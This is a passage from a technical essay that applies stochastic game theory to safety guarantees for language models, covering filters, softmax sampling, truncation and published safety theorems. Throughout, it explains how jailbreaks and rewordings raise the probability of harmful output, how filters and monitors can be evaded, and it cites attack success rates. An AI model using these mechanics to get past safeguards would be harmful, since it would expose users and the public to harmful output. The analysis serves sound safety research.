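The proviso about possible transitions is essential, as Chatterjee shows with a two-state system that has no players. If the system starts in one state and never leaves it, the probability of reaching the other is 0. Adding a transition to the other state with any probability ε > 0, however small, raises the probability of eventually reaching it from 0 to 1.

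The coded check is exposed to the same error. Suppose the developer overlooked a timeout that makes the mail program send one message in a million without checking the address. Each attempt then causes harm with probability 0.01 × 0.01 × 0.000001, or one in ten billion. That is a very good safeguard by most standards, but safety is no longer sure. Because the attacker can retry without limit, harm is almost sure, so a single overlooked transition has moved the game from the last row of the table to the one above it. If the developer had also banned attackers after three attempts, safety would still not be sure, but the probability of harm would be about three in ten billion.

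Chatterjee argues that developers often know which transitions are possible and only have to estimate their probabilities, because they know which variables each step of a program can change. This is plausible for the logic of a mail program, but less so for timeouts, faulty updates and forgotten interfaces, which developers tend to leave out of the model because they don't think of them.

A developer who wants to prove sure safety but is unsure whether a transition can occur should include it among the moves of chance or of the attacker. Including one that can't occur may make the proof fail needlessly, but it can't make an unsafe system look safe. The developer should leave out any defender move that might not be available, because a proof that relies on a shutdown command is worthless if the command doesn't work.

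### If the defender isn't surely safe, the attacker has a chance

The attractor algorithm also produces the defender's strategy. An attacker's state outside the attractor has no move into the attractor, or the state would have joined. Likewise, a chance state outside has no outcome that leads in, and a defender's state outside has at least one move that stays outside. A defender who always picks such a move keeps every possible play that starts outside the attractor away from Harm. Doyen and colleagues call a region like the set of states outside the attractor a trap for the player who wants to leave it.

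In a finite turn-based game, therefore, at every state either the attacker has a positive guarantee of reaching harm or the defender has a sure guarantee of avoiding it. If a developer can't prove sure safety because it is false, and not just because the proof is too hard, then a single attack strategy has at least some fixed positive chance of reaching harm against every defence the game allows. The algorithm also produces this strategy, in which the attacker moves to a state of lower rank on each of its turns.

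*Solving Qualitative Multi-Objective Stochastic Games* (Graf, Lin and Majumdar, 2026) calls an objective determined if, in every game, one player has a single strategy that wins against every strategy of the other. Reachability and safety objectives are determined at both the almost-sure and the positive grade. So for these objectives, if no attack strategy works against every defence, a single defence stops every attack. Without determinacy, it would follow only that each attack has some defence, possibly a different one for each.

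For any state the second algorithm removes, Webster constructs a single defender strategy that keeps the probability of harm from that state at or below a fixed number smaller than 1, whatever the attacker does. So if the attacker lacks an almost-sure guarantee, the defender has a bounded positive guarantee of safety.

Each state of a finite turn-based game therefore falls into one of three regions: harm is almost sure, safety is sure, or both players have bounded positive guarantees. The last region is wide enough to include both the single-attempt game, where the probability of harm is 0.0001, and a game where it is 0.999. Only the value of the game shows which side is better off in this region.

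### When the players can't see everything

An attacker of a commercial product usually doesn't know which filter is running, and the defender doesn't know which users are attackers. To see how this changes the guarantees, suppose the developer secretly and permanently installs one of two filters. One misses requests framed as role-play, and the other misses requests written in code. For simplicity, suppose also that the model complies with every request that gets through.

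An attacker who knows which filter is running succeeds at the first attempt. If the attacker doesn't know and a blocked message brings a ban, the developer can hold the probability of harm to 1/2 by choosing the filter with a coin toss, and the attacker can secure 1/2 by choosing the attack the same way. Without the ban, secrecy delays the attacker by at most one attempt. The attacker tries role-play first, and if the filter blocks it, the filter must be the one that misses code, so a second attempt using code succeeds.

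Bertrand, Genest and Gimbert (2008), in *Determinacy and Decidability of Reachability Games with Partial Observation on Both Sides*, prove what can happen in all finite games of this kind. Their players move simultaneously. Each knows the rules and the starting probabilities, and afterwards sees only their own moves and private signals, which may reveal the state fully, partly or not at all. With the attacker as the player who wants to reach the target, exactly one of these statements is true:

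- the attacker can reach harm almost surely;
- the defender can avoid harm surely;
- both players have positive guarantees.

With the ban, the two-filter game belongs to the last case. Without it, the attacker reaches harm almost surely, and in fact surely.

The proof that separates sure safety from the other cases uses beliefs in place of states. A player's belief is the set of all states the game could be in, given the signals so far. The algorithm starts with a list of every belief that contains no harm state. It removes a belief if every move the defender could make might be followed by a signal that leads to a belief not on the list, and repeats this until the list stops changing. If the defender's starting belief remains on the list, the defender can always choose a move that leads to another belief on the list, and so is surely safe. If it doesn't remain, an attacker who picks every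 move at random has a positive chance of causing harm.

A random attacker uses no information, so what the attacker can see does not affect whether the defender is surely safe. Hiding the filter can reduce the attacker's guarantee from almost-sure to positive, as in the game with a ban, but secrecy about the defence cannot make the defender surely safe if the defender would not be surely safe without it.

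Deciding whether the attacker has an almost-sure attack or the defender has a positive chance of safety is harder, because the defender has to consider what the attacker believes. Bertrand and colleagues explain that the defender's easiest route is to reach, with some probability, a state from which safety is sure. The attacker will therefore avoid any belief that includes such a state. Doing so may rule out some routes to harm, which gives the defender a positive guarantee from further beliefs. The attacker then has to avoid these too, and this repeats until no new beliefs appear.

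When both players have positive guarantees, one guarantee can be stronger than the other. The attacker's random strategy wins with at least some fixed positive probability, whatever the defender does. The defender's chance of winning is also always positive, but it may get arbitrarily close to zero depending on how the attacker plays, as the thrower's does in hide-or-run. Bertrand and colleagues therefore warn that a positive guarantee isn't enough to determine whether the value of the game is zero.

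### What hidden information costs

Beliefs make the computation much larger, because a game with 20 states has more than a million sets of states. The table compares the work needed to answer four questions about reaching a target. "Undecidable" means no algorithm can answer the question correctly for every game.

| Can the player reach the target... | Turn-based, both players see the state | Both players see only signals |
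|---|---|---|
| with positive probability? | Linear time | Exponential time |
| with probability 1? | Polynomial time | Doubly exponential time |
| with probability as close to 1 as desired? | Polynomial time, same answer as the row above | Undecidable |
| with probability at least 1/2? | Each answer has a short proof, which may be hard to find | Undecidable |

The last entry comes from Chatterjee and Doyen, who point out that this question is undecidable even for one player facing only chance. *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) reports the same for the row above. The probability of harm is more informative than a grade, and one can compute it when the players have full information. When information is hidden, no general method decides whether that probability can reach a given threshold, but one can still decide whether harm is almost sure,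 possible or excluded.

Some of these questions become decidable when the players' memory is restricted. If the player may use only a fixed amount of memory, the 2024 paper shows that the limit-sure question is NP-complete, so a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, though finding one may take very long. For objectives about what happens again and again, such as answering every request, even the almost-sure and positive questions are undecidable in general. However, *The Complexity of Partial-observation Stochastic Parity Games With Finite-memory Strategies* (Chatterjee, Doyen and colleagues, 2014) shows that they can be answered in exponential time if one player sees everything and the other must use a strategy with finite memory.

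The strategies can require enormous amounts of memory. *Qualitative Determinacy and Decidability of Stochastic Games with Signals*, which extends the three-way theorem, shows that some games require a doubly exponential number of memory states. Chatterjee and Doyen find that a player who can't randomise may need even more memory, growing as a tower of exponentials (2 to the power of 2 to the power of 2, and so on) whose height depends on the size of the game.

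Oddly, this happens when the player sees everything and the opponent doesn't. In the reverse situation, exponential memory is enough. Chatterjee and Doyen explain that better information lets a player win from more states, but the additional wins can require very complicated strategies.

The memory needed also depends on whether players can see the results of their own random choices. When both players have partial information, exponential memory is enough for an almost-sure guarantee if they can see these results, but Chatterjee and Doyen prove that the memory needed is again a tower of exponentials if the players can't. A language model sees the results of its own random choices because it reads the tokens it has already produced. But if a router secretly picks one of several safeguards, the model behind it may not see which one was picked.

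These are worst-case results, and a particular product may be much easier to analyse. They still make it unlikely that a developer could compute a guarantee for a detailed model of a deployed system in which both sides hide information from each other. A coarser model that gives the attacker full information takes less computation to analyse. Chatterjee and Doyen note that a strategy that wins against a fully informed opponent also wins against a less informed one, so a proof of safety in the coarser model carries over to the detailed one.

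### Staying safe without refusing everything

A system that refused every request would be safe, so a useful requirement is that the system never causes harm and also has a positive chance of finishing the task. A single defender strategy must provide both guarantees against every attacker.

Let the office assistant now summarise a web page for an honest user, and let the attacker write part of that page. The attacker can choose the text but can't withdraw the user's request. After reading the page, the defender has three moves:

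- Refuse, which ends the game without harm and without a summary.
- Act directly, which delivers the summary with probability 0.99 and leaks the file with probability 0.01.
- Act through a coded check, which never lets the file out but withholds one reply in ten, so that the summary arrives with probability 0.9.

Acting through the check meets both demands. Refusing meets only the safety demand, and acting directly meets only the other one. Tossing a coin to choose between refusing and acting directly doesn't help, because the file still leaks with probability 0.005.

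Graf and colleagues prove that a simple procedure finds such a strategy whenever one exists. It first computes the region in which the defender can surely avoid harm, and deletes every defender move that leads out of it. In the example, this deletes the move of acting directly. The procedure then determines whether the defender can still finish the task with positive probability in the remaining game. This step is an ordinary attractor computation in which the defender tries to reach the target "summary delivered". Acting through the check leads there, so the defender can still finish the task with positive probability.

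The order matters because a strategy for finishing the task may depend on moves that safety rules out. If the developer removed the coded check from the example, the defender could still meet each demand separately, but the procedure would correctly report that no strategy meets both. The attacker can also target usefulness instead of safety. If some text on the page made the check withhold every reply, the file would remain safe, but the defender could no longer guarantee a chance of delivering the summary.

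A positive chance of finishing is a weak demand, since a system that completes one task in a million would satisfy it. The same procedure also works with stronger demands. If the assistant can try again whenever the check withholds a reply, it delivers the summary with probability 1, so the two demands become sure safety and almost-sure completion.

Graf and colleagues extend this to any list of almost-sure and positive demands joined by "and", where each demand concerns reaching or avoiding a set of states. In every such game, one of the players has a winning strategy. Determining which player has it is a PSPACE-complete problem, meaning that it needs only a moderate amount of memory but may take exponential time. Long lists make the problem hard because a strategy may have to remember which targets the play has already reached. With one safety demand and one task, two attractor computations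 are enough to find the winner.

If every demand need only be met with positive probability, the defender can handle them separately. The defender finds a strategy for each demand, picks one of these strategies at the start with equal probability, and follows it throughout. With ten demands, each is still met with at least a tenth of the probability that its own strategy achieves, which is above zero. The mixture meets an almost-sure demand only if every strategy in it does.

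Combining demands with both "and" and "or" can produce games that neither player wins. In a small example from Graf and colleagues, player 1 either goes to state A, which ends the game, or passes the choice to player 2, who picks B or C. Player 1 demands that the game either reach B with probability 1, or reach A and C each with positive probability.

Neither player has a strategy that wins against every strategy of the other. If player 1 always passes, player 2 wins by sometimes picking C, because then B isn't certain and A is impossible. If player 1 sometimes goes to A, player 2 wins by always picking B, because then B isn't certain and C is impossible. But player 2 loses by always picking B if player 1 always passes, and loses by sometimes picking C if player 1 mixes the two moves.

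Deciding whether player 1 has a winning strategy is also much harder for such mixed demands. The problem is NEXPTIME-hard, so even checking a proposed solution can take exponential time, and Graf and colleagues leave open whether any algorithm can solve it for the full range of combinations. They point out that conditional promises have this form, because "if the assumption holds, the system keeps its guarantee" means that either the assumption fails or the guarantee holds. A developer who promises safety only under certain assumptions about users may therefore face a game with no clear winner, even though the game for the unconditional promise would have had one.

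## Whether a language model can give harmful output zero probability

For safety objectives, sure and almost-sure guarantees coincide, so a defender that avoids harm with probability 1 must make harm impossible. To do that, a language model would have to give every harmful reply a probability of exactly zero. But softmax, the usual way of turning a model's calculations into probabilities, gives every finite reply a probability above zero, however much safety training the model has had.

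### Why every finite string remains possible

Before each token, the network computes a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then converts these scores into probabilities. In the definition that Cotterell, Svete and colleagues (2024) give in *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling*, a token with score xᵢ receives the probability

exp(xᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(xⱼ / T),

where T is the temperature and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. The exponential of a finite number is always above zero, so a token can have probability zero only if its score is minus infinity. An ordinary trained network produces finite scores.

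The probability of a whole reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, including an end-of-text token that stops generation, so every finite reply also has a probability above zero. If the program samples directly from the softmax probabilities, every string that fits within the output limit is a possible reply to every prompt. A prompt therefore belongs to the attractor of the harm states if any such string would be a harmful reply to it.

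Safety training changes the scores by finite amounts, so it can make a token much less likely but not impossible. At temperature 1, lowering a token's score by 10 while the others stay the same divides its odds by about 22,000, and lowering it by 20 divides them by about 485 million. Ordinary training also discourages zero probabilities. Hewitt, Manning and Liang (2022) point out in *Truncation Sampling as Language Model Desmoothing* that the penalty for a token that occurs in the training text is the negative logarithm of its predicted probability, which grows without limit as that probability approaches zero. A model therefore gets a lower penalty by giving every token a little probability than by ruling out one that later occurs.

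Most current language models are transformers, whose token probabilities also have a common lower bound above zero. *A Measure-Theoretic Characterization of Tight Language Models* (Du, Torroba Hennigen and colleagues, 2022) proves that in a transformer with a fixed number of layers, the vectors used to compute the scores stay within a bounded region, however long the text is. The probability of the end-of-text token therefore never falls below some fixed number above zero, and the same reasoning applies to every other token. If η is the smallest of these lower bounds, a harmful string of n tokens has a probability of at least ηⁿ after any prompt or earlier conversation.

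Rounding on real computers can make a token's probability exactly zero. In common 32-bit arithmetic at temperature 1, this happens when the token's score is more than about 104 below the highest score. But these zeros depend on the number format and the scores, not on whether the token leads to harm, and a different prompt can narrow the gap enough to give the token a positive probability.

### The probability of a 50-token reply

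Suppose a harmful reply is 50 tokens long, counting the end-of-text token. The model almost always refuses, so the reply's first token has a probability of only one in a million. Once the reply has begun this way, each of the other 49 tokens fits well and has probability 0.7. With these invented numbers, the probability of the whole string is

10⁻⁶ × 0.7⁴⁹ ≈ 2.6 × 10⁻¹⁴.

If users sent this prompt a million times a day, the string would appear about once in 100,000 years.

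But the same harmful content can take many forms. If half of all replies that begin with this token are harmful, the probability of a harmful reply is at least 5 × 10⁻⁷, about 20 million times the probability of the single string. At a million prompts a day, that is at least one harmful reply every two days on average.

A developer therefore needs the total probability of all harmful strings. *Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (2026) defines the problem as finding the probability that a model's output is harmful, given the model, a prompt and an output length. The paper also assumes that a harmful reply stays harmful whatever tokens follow. Harm is then a state that the game can enter but never leave, as in the reachability games above.

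### Possible replies and replies likely enough to matter

The softmax formula shows that a harmful reply is possible, but not how often one will occur. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) gives a benchmark. If a model receives a million queries a day and each has a one-in-a-million chance of a harmful reply, it produces one harmful reply a day on average. At one in a trillion, it would produce one about every 2,700 years, though both models have the same grade of guarantee.

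Nobody can measure such small probabilities by counting failures, so Angell and colleagues use a method called importance sampling:

1. They build an unsafe version of the model by adding a vector to its internal activations that makes refusals less likely.
2. They draw replies from the unsafe version, and a judge marks each as harmful or harmless.
3. They weight each harmful reply by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one.
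4. The sum of these weights, divided by the number of draws, estimates how often the original model would reply harmfully.

They also had another model, Grok-3, reword each request 25 times without trying to trick the target. One request asked how to make someone feel inferior because of their gender. For Microsoft's Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful answer was 5 × 10⁻¹² for the original wording and 0.0015 for the worst rewording, about 300 million times higher. At a million queries a day, the original wording would produce a harmful answer about once in 550 years, and the worst rewording would produce about 1,500 a day.

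For another model, Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate was 0.0 for the original request and 0.14 after one rewording. The first estimate was zero because it came from a limited number of draws; softmax sampling gives every finite reply a positive probability.

The smallest estimates are uncertain because Angell and colleagues checked their method against 10,000 ordinary draws per request, too few to confirm a figure like 5 × 10⁻¹². They also tested small models without outside safeguards. There is better evidence that wording has a large effect, because ordinary sampling from the rewordings with the highest estimates did produce harmful replies after fewer draws. A tiny probability for one prompt is therefore weak evidence of a tiny probability for another prompt with the same meaning.

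### Truncated sampling removes tokens, not meanings

Many systems don't sample from the full softmax distribution. They first discard the less likely tokens, which gives those tokens a probability of exactly zero. Hewitt and colleagues write this as

P′(x) = P(x) / Z if x is in the allowed set A, and 0 otherwise,

where Z is the total probability of the tokens in A. Top-k sampling keeps the k most likely tokens. Top-p sampling keeps the smallest group of most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p.

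Suppose that after a harmful request the first token is "I" with probability 0.90, "Sorry" with 0.07, "Sure" with 0.02 and something else with 0.01. With p set to 0.95, top-p sampling keeps only "I" and "Sorry", so no reply can begin with "Sure". But a reply that begins with "I" can still answer the request instead of refusing it. Rewording the request might also raise the probability of "Sure" to 0.2, which would return it to the allowed set.

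The cut-off depends only on how likely a token is, so it also removes a lot of harmless language. In *The Truncation Blind Spot*, Garcés Arias, Heumann and colleagues (2026) measured how often the next token in human-written text fell outside the allowed set. Across five open models, top-k sampling with k = 10 excluded about 18 percent of the tokens people had chosen, and top-p sampling with p = 0.9 excluded about 8 percent. Changing the temperature alone excludes none, since it only rescales the probabilities.

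Truncation can also make a harmful string more likely. Dividing by Z raises the probability of every token that remains, by a factor of up to 1/0.9 when p is 0.9. If truncation removes none of the tokens in a 50-token harmful string, the string can become up to 194 times as likely as it was without truncation.

A truncated model could still be surely safe for a particular prompt if every harmful reply needed at least one discarded token. Proving this would require checking every surviving reply. Even if only two tokens remained at each step, there would be about 10¹⁵ strings of 50 tokens. Cotterell and colleagues describe sparsemax, an alternative to softmax that can produce exact zeros without a separate truncation step. Like truncation, sparsemax assigns zeros by score, so it has the same limitation.

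### Deterministic decoding gives each prompt one reply

*Closing the Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration* (Finlayson, Koller and colleagues, 2023) describes greedy decoding as the extreme case of truncation, in which only the most likely token remains. If nothing else in the system is random, the same prompt always produces the same reply, so the probability of harm for each prompt is either 0 or 1.

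The developer then needs to know whether any prompt gets a harmful reply. Safety is sure if none does, but if one does, an attacker who sends it succeeds every time. With a vocabulary of 30,000 tokens, there are more than 10⁴⁴⁷ prompts of 100 tokens, too many to check one by one.

Greedy decoding stops an attacker who only repeats a failed prompt, but not one who rewords it. It can also turn a moderate risk of harmful output into a certainty. Suppose a single token decides whether the model refuses or complies. If rewording the prompt raises the complying token's probability from 49 to 51 percent, the probability of compliance under greedy decoding jumps from 0 to 1. As in the tests by Kapoor and colleagues, a refusal under greedy decoding doesn't show how close the model was to complying.

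### A filter excludes only what it recognises

A filter that checks each reply before the user sees it can give a string exactly zero probability of reaching the user, even if the model would produce it. If the filter blocks every harmful string, safety is sure. Whether it can do so while letting every other string through is a harder question.

*No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) shows that, for a model that can produce every finite string, a perfect filter exists exactly when some algorithm can always determine whether a string is forbidden. An idealised model with no truncation and no length limit can produce every finite string, because softmax gives every token a positive probability.

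A perfect filter is easy to write if the rule is a list of banned phrases, but may not exist if the rule concerns what a reply would do. Suppose the filter must block exactly those programs that would delete a certain file. For any program Q that doesn't touch the file, we can write a new program that runs Q and then deletes the file. The new program deletes the file if and only if Q finishes, so a perfect filter could determine whether any such Q finishes. This is the halting problem, which no algorithm can solve.

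For rules of this kind, Amer and colleagues prove that any filter that blocks every forbidden string also blocks infinitely many permitted ones. Sure safety is still possible, but it makes the model somewhat less useful.

In practice, a filter can block every forbidden string while rarely blocking a permitted one. For any fixed distribution of outputs, some finite list of strings contains more than 99.9 percent of the probability. A filter that passes only the permitted strings on this list never lets a forbidden one through, and blocks a permitted one less than 0.1 percent of the time. However, the theorem doesn't provide a general method for deciding which strings on the list are permitted, and an attacker can change which outputs are common. If outputs have a maximum length, there are finitely many forbidden strings, so a perfect filter exists, though finding it may be infeasible.

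Deployed filters are usually imperfect at classifying text by its meaning. A filter that recognises dangerous instructions in plain English might miss them in a cipher, and any string it passes keeps the probability the model gave it. The coded check in the office-assistant example avoids this problem because it blocks an action without interpreting the text that led to it.

### What Wolf and colleagues proved in 2023

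In *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023) gave an influential argument that a positive probability of harmful output would not stay tiny for every prompt. If it did, it might not worry a developer. At the time, users were getting ChatGPT to break its rules by asking it to play a malicious character, and the paper's theorem offers an explanation of why this worked.

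They treat the model's distribution over text as a mixture of a badly behaved part P₋ and a well-behaved part P₊:

P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊.

The weight α may be tiny but must be above zero. A scoring function rates each sentence from −1 (very bad) to +1 (very good). The theorem makes two further assumptions:

- After any prompt, the average score of the next sentence from P₋ is at most some negative number γ.
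- The two parts remain distinguishable. In text drawn from P₋, each new sentence favours P₋ over P₊ by more than β on average, measured as the logarithm of the ratio of the two probabilities.

Under these assumptions, for every tolerance ε above zero there is a prompt that brings the whole model's average score below γ + ε. A prompt of

(log(1/α) + log(1/ε) + log 4) / β

sentences is long enough.

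The proof uses the prompt as evidence about which part is producing the text. After a prompt s, the odds of P₋ against P₊ are

α / (1 − α) × P₋(s) / P₊(s).

If the attacker writes sentences typical of P₋, each multiplies the odds by roughly e^β. If α = 2 × 10⁻⁹, so that log(1/α) is about 20, and β = 5, the odds are about even after four sentences and about 150 to 1 after five. For ε = 0.1, the formula also gives five sentences. If further safety training made α another 22,000 times smaller, the attacker would need only two more sentences.

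The result also covers some defences. If the system generates n replies and shows the best-behaved one, the prompt an attacker needs grows by only log(n)/β sentences, or about 1.4 sentences for a thousand replies when β is 5. A fixed opening prompt that tells the model to behave well lengthens the required attack roughly in proportion to the opening prompt's length.

Wolf and colleagues tested the idea on Llama 2 13B chat. They couldn't extract P₋ from the model, so they trained a copy to be disagreeable and used its sentences as prompts for the original. The original model's behaviour worsened as these prompts grew longer, and they estimated from fitted values that the turning point came at about three sentences. The default safety prompt delayed the change by about one sentence.

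The assumptions are much stronger than a positive probability of harm. A model could produce a harmful sentence with probability one in a billion after any text, so that no prompt makes harm more likely. This model has no suitable part P₋. If harmful sentences score −1 and all others +1, P₋ would have to produce a harmful sentence more than half the time, so the full model would have to produce n harmful sentences in a row with probability above α/2ⁿ. The actual probability is 10⁻⁹ⁿ, which is lower than α/2ⁿ for large n and any positive α. The summary claim that prompts can bring out any behaviour with a non-zero probability therefore holds only for models that fit the mixture assumption.

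It is unclear how well real models fit the theorem's assumptions. The experiment used a trained substitute for P₋, and one model's disagreeable remarks are weak evidence about other harmful output, such as weapons instructions. The theorem also covers only the score of the next sentence, assumes that every sentence has a true score, and applies to a fixed model without an outside filter. Wolf and colleagues acknowledge most of these limits and show that a weaker form of distinguishability, which fades slowly with length, can be enough.

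Later work supports the broad conclusion more than the mechanism. *Mission Impossible* (2024) separates a prompt into a harmful concept and the query around it. Under its assumptions, an attacker can move a model from safe to harmful output by changing the query, even though the model answers the direct request safely. One assumption is that the model can explain harmful concepts meaningfully, so this result doesn't follow from positive probability alone either. The rewordings that Angell and colleagues tested show that prompts can raise tiny probabilities enormously. But these rewordings were single ordinary questions, not long passages of bad text, and the six worst in the paper's main examples reached probabilities between 0.0014 and 0.45, not close to 1. No result here shows that, for every softmax model, every harmful behaviour has a prompt that makes it likely.

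### An almost-sure guarantee that language models do have

The positive probabilities that prevent sure safety also guarantee that a reply ends almost surely. In principle, a model could keep producing tokens forever. Du and colleagues call a model tight if the probability of this is zero. In game terms, the end-of-text token is the target of a reachability objective, and a tight model reaches it almost surely.

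A language model is tight if the end-of-text token has probability at least some constant c > 0 at every step, because a reply then continues past n steps with probability at most (1 − c)ⁿ. Repeated throws are enough in left-or-right for the same reason. Fixed-depth transformers have such a lower bound, so sampling from their full softmax distribution ends almost surely, though not surely.

The floor may even shrink as the text grows, provided it shrinks slowly enough. Suppose the end-of-text token has a probability of at least f(t) at step t. Since 1 − x is never greater than e⁻ˣ, the probability of continuing past step n is at most

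exp(−(f(1) + f(2) + … + f(n))).

If the sum grows without limit, this goes to zero and the model is tight.

For example, let the probability of stopping at step t be exactly 1/(t + 1). The reply continues past n steps with probability

1/2 × 2/3 × … × n/(n + 1) = 1/(n + 1),

so it ends almost surely. Its expected length is infinite, however, because the sum of these probabilities over all n has no limit. In the finite games above, an almost-sure guarantee came with a finite expected time. That fails here because the probability of stopping depends on the length of the text, so the game has infinitely many states.

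If the stopping probability shrinks too fast, there is a positive chance that the text never ends. Du and colleagues construct a small recurrent network, an older design than the transformer, in which the stopping probability starts at 50 percent and then falls to 27, 12, 5 and 2 percent, and so on. It is always above zero, yet the reply ends with probability of only about 0.702 and continues forever with probability 0.298. The thrower in hide-or-run used the same effect when she shrank her throwing probabilities to keep some chance of never throwing.

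Leakage can also come from a state that the model can never leave. In another of their examples, after the letter a, the model writes another a with probability 0.7, writes b with probability 0.2 and stops with probability 0.1. After b, it can only write b again. The model therefore eventually stops with probability 1/3 and ends up writing b forever with probability 2/3.

Du and colleagues make this example tight by letting the model stop with probability 0.1 after b as well. But the guarantee holds only when sampling from the full distribution. Greedy decoding always picks a after a, so it never stops. Top-p sampling with p = 0.9 never stops either, because a and b together reach 0.9 after an a, and b alone reaches it after a b. The truncation that could remove a harmful token therefore always removes the end-of-text token here. A fixed limit on output length solves this problem by making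 it sure that every reply ends.

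## What published safety theorems for language models prove

Several papers state theorems under which a model's replies are certainly or almost surely safe, even though softmax sampling gives every harmful reply a positive probability. These results are compatible because the theorems describe an ideal strategy, while the accompanying experiments test a system that only approximates it. A theorem's practical value depends on how much of its guarantee still holds for the approximate system.

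### A safety budget for each reply

*Almost Surely Safe Alignment of Large Language Models at Inference-Time* (Ji, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) presents InferenceGuard, which searches for a safe reply while the model writes and leaves the model's parameters unchanged. The paper treats writing as a single-player problem in which the player adds one token at a time. A cost function gives each partial reply a safety cost of zero or more, and the total must stay within a budget d. The finished reply also receives a separate task cost, which is low if the reply is helpful.

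A common approach limits only the expected total, so a few very harmful replies can hide among many harmless ones. InferenceGuard instead makes the remaining budget part of the state. It starts at z₀ = d, and after each token it becomes

zₜ₊₁ = (zₜ − cₜ) / γ,

where cₜ is the latest safety cost and γ is a discount factor that gives later costs less weight. With a budget of 10, no discounting and costs of 4, 3 and 5, the remaining budget falls to 6, then 3, then −2. Costs can't be negative, so an exhausted budget never recovers. Once the budget has run out, the task cost becomes infinite.

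The safety theorem assumes that an optimal strategy exists and has finite expected cost. Under these assumptions, the strategy stays within the budget almost surely. The proof is a single step, since if over-budget replies had positive probability, their infinite cost would make the expected cost infinite.

Ji and colleagues explain "almost surely" as "with a probability approaching one", which describes a limit-sure guarantee, but their proof gives a probability of exactly 1. Because replies have a maximum length, almost-sure safety is again the same as sure safety.

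The theorem is therefore stronger than the paper's explanation of it, but most of the result follows directly from the assumption that expected cost is finite, which already means that over-budget replies have probability zero. A developer would still have to show that every prompt has at least one reply within the budget. A fixed refusal would normally be such a reply.

The working system also replaces the infinite penalty with a large number n, and a finite expected cost then proves nothing. Suppose the best safe reply to a prompt has a cost of 5 and n is 100. A strategy that exceeds the budget with probability q and otherwise gives this reply has an expected cost of

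5(1 − q) + 100q = 5 + 95q,

which is finite for every q. A perfect optimiser would still choose q = 0, but an imperfect search might not.

InferenceGuard's search samples a batch of continuations, each 32 tokens long, and keeps the highest-scoring ones. If none looks safe, it samples again and avoids the tokens that failed. After the last permitted round, it continues with the ones it has, even if none looks safe. The experiments allowed two rounds, with 128 continuations each in one setting. If every continuation independently had a 99 percent chance of exceeding the budget, there would be about an 8 percent chance that all 256 exceeded it.

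Ji and colleagues tested the system on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset. They counted a reply as safe if its total cost under a learned cost model was at most 10. For Alpaca-7B, a model without safety training, the share of safe replies rose from 29.47 to 91.04 percent. For Beaver-7B-v3, which had safety training, it rose from 75.89 to 100 percent.

About 9% of the Alpaca replies exceeded the budget, so that system doesn't have the property in the theorem. The Beaver result is consistent with the property but can't show that it holds for untested prompts. The same cost model guided the search and graded the results, so its mistakes wouldn't show up in either step. The safety method also raised the average time per reply from about 1 second to 71 seconds for Alpaca and 39 seconds for Beaver.

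The theorem does not model an attacker. Ji and colleagues set adversarial robustness aside and leave jailbreaks to future work, including whether the guarantee would still hold under them. Formally, the result applies to any prompt that meets its conditions, even a jailbreak. But an attacker could target the cost model, because a harmful reply stays within the budget if the cost model assigns it a low cost.

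### An average score can hide unsafe replies

The self-play method of Liu and colleagues does include an attacker. Their theorem concerns a Nash equilibrium, which is a pair of strategies where neither player can gain by changing only its own. A reward model gives each exchange a score of −1 if the reply is unsafe and between 0 and 1 if it is safe, with 0 for a plain refusal. The defender's objective is to maximize this score, and the attacker's is to minimize it. Liu and colleagues prove that, at equilibrium, the defender's reply to every prompt scores at least 0 and is therefore safe.

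The proof is by contradiction:

1. Suppose the defender's reply to some prompt is unsafe and scores −1.
2. An attacker who always sends this prompt holds the defender's average score to −1.
3. The attacker's equilibrium strategy must do at least as well, so the average at equilibrium is also −1.
4. A defender who refuses everything would average 0. The defender would gain by switching, so the pair was not an equilibrium.

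This proof assumes each prompt has a single fixed reply. If the defender picks replies at random, the same reasoning shows only that the average score for each prompt isn't negative. Wen, He and colleagues (2026) point out this limitation in *MAGIC* when they compare the theorem with their own.

An average of zero or more leaves plenty of room for harm. Suppose safe replies to a prompt score 0.5, and the model gives a safe reply 70 percent of the time and an unsafe one 30 percent of the time. The average is

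0.7 × 0.5 − 0.3 × 1 = 0.05.

If safe replies score s, the probability of an unsafe reply can be as high as s / (1 + s). That is about 9 percent for s = 0.1, a third for s = 0.5 and half for s = 1. No safe reply can score more than 1, so the theorem gives a bounded positive guarantee: for every prompt, the probability of a safe reply is at least 1/2.

A defender at equilibrium gains from dropping its unsafe replies only on prompts that the attacker sends. Suppose there are two prompts. On prompt A, the defender's best score is 0, which it gets by refusing. On prompt B, it mixes safe and unsafe replies as above and averages 0.05.

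If the attacker always sends A, neither player has a reason to change. Switching to B would raise the score, which the attacker doesn't want, and the defender gains nothing from improving its replies to a prompt it never receives. Their strategies therefore form a Nash equilibrium, even though B would get an unsafe reply 30 percent of the time. An equilibrium rules out all unsafe replies to prompts that the training attacker sends, but not to prompts it never sends, which a new attacker might try.

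Liu and colleagues state that the theorem describes an equilibrium and does not guarantee that training will reach one. Their training includes extra rewards, such as one for following a set format. They interpret these rewards as constraints on the strategies each player may use, and argue that the theorem applies unchanged.

One of these constraints forbids the defender to refuse harmless requests, but the proof's fourth step relies on a defender who refuses everything. The proof would instead need a defender who answers harmless requests safely and refuses harmful ones, however the attacker words them. Whether such a defender exists is close to the question the theorem was supposed to settle.

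In the experiments, the training made models safer, but many attacks still worked. For Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate of disguised harmful prompts from the WildJailbreak collection fell from 74.2 to 37.2 percent, and the success rate of X-Teaming, an automated multi-turn attack, fell from 76 to 66 percent.

### A theorem about every possible reply

Wen and colleagues obtain a stronger result by taking into account that the defender sees the attacker's prompt before replying. They use a subgame perfect equilibrium, which requires the defender to give the best possible reply to every prompt, including prompts the attacker never sends. This excludes the equilibrium with prompts A and B, because the defender would have to stop giving unsafe replies to B.

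Their theorem assumes that unsafe replies have negative scores and that every prompt has some fallback, such as a refusal, with a score of at least 0. It concludes that every reply in the support of the defender's equilibrium strategy is safe. The proof runs as follows:

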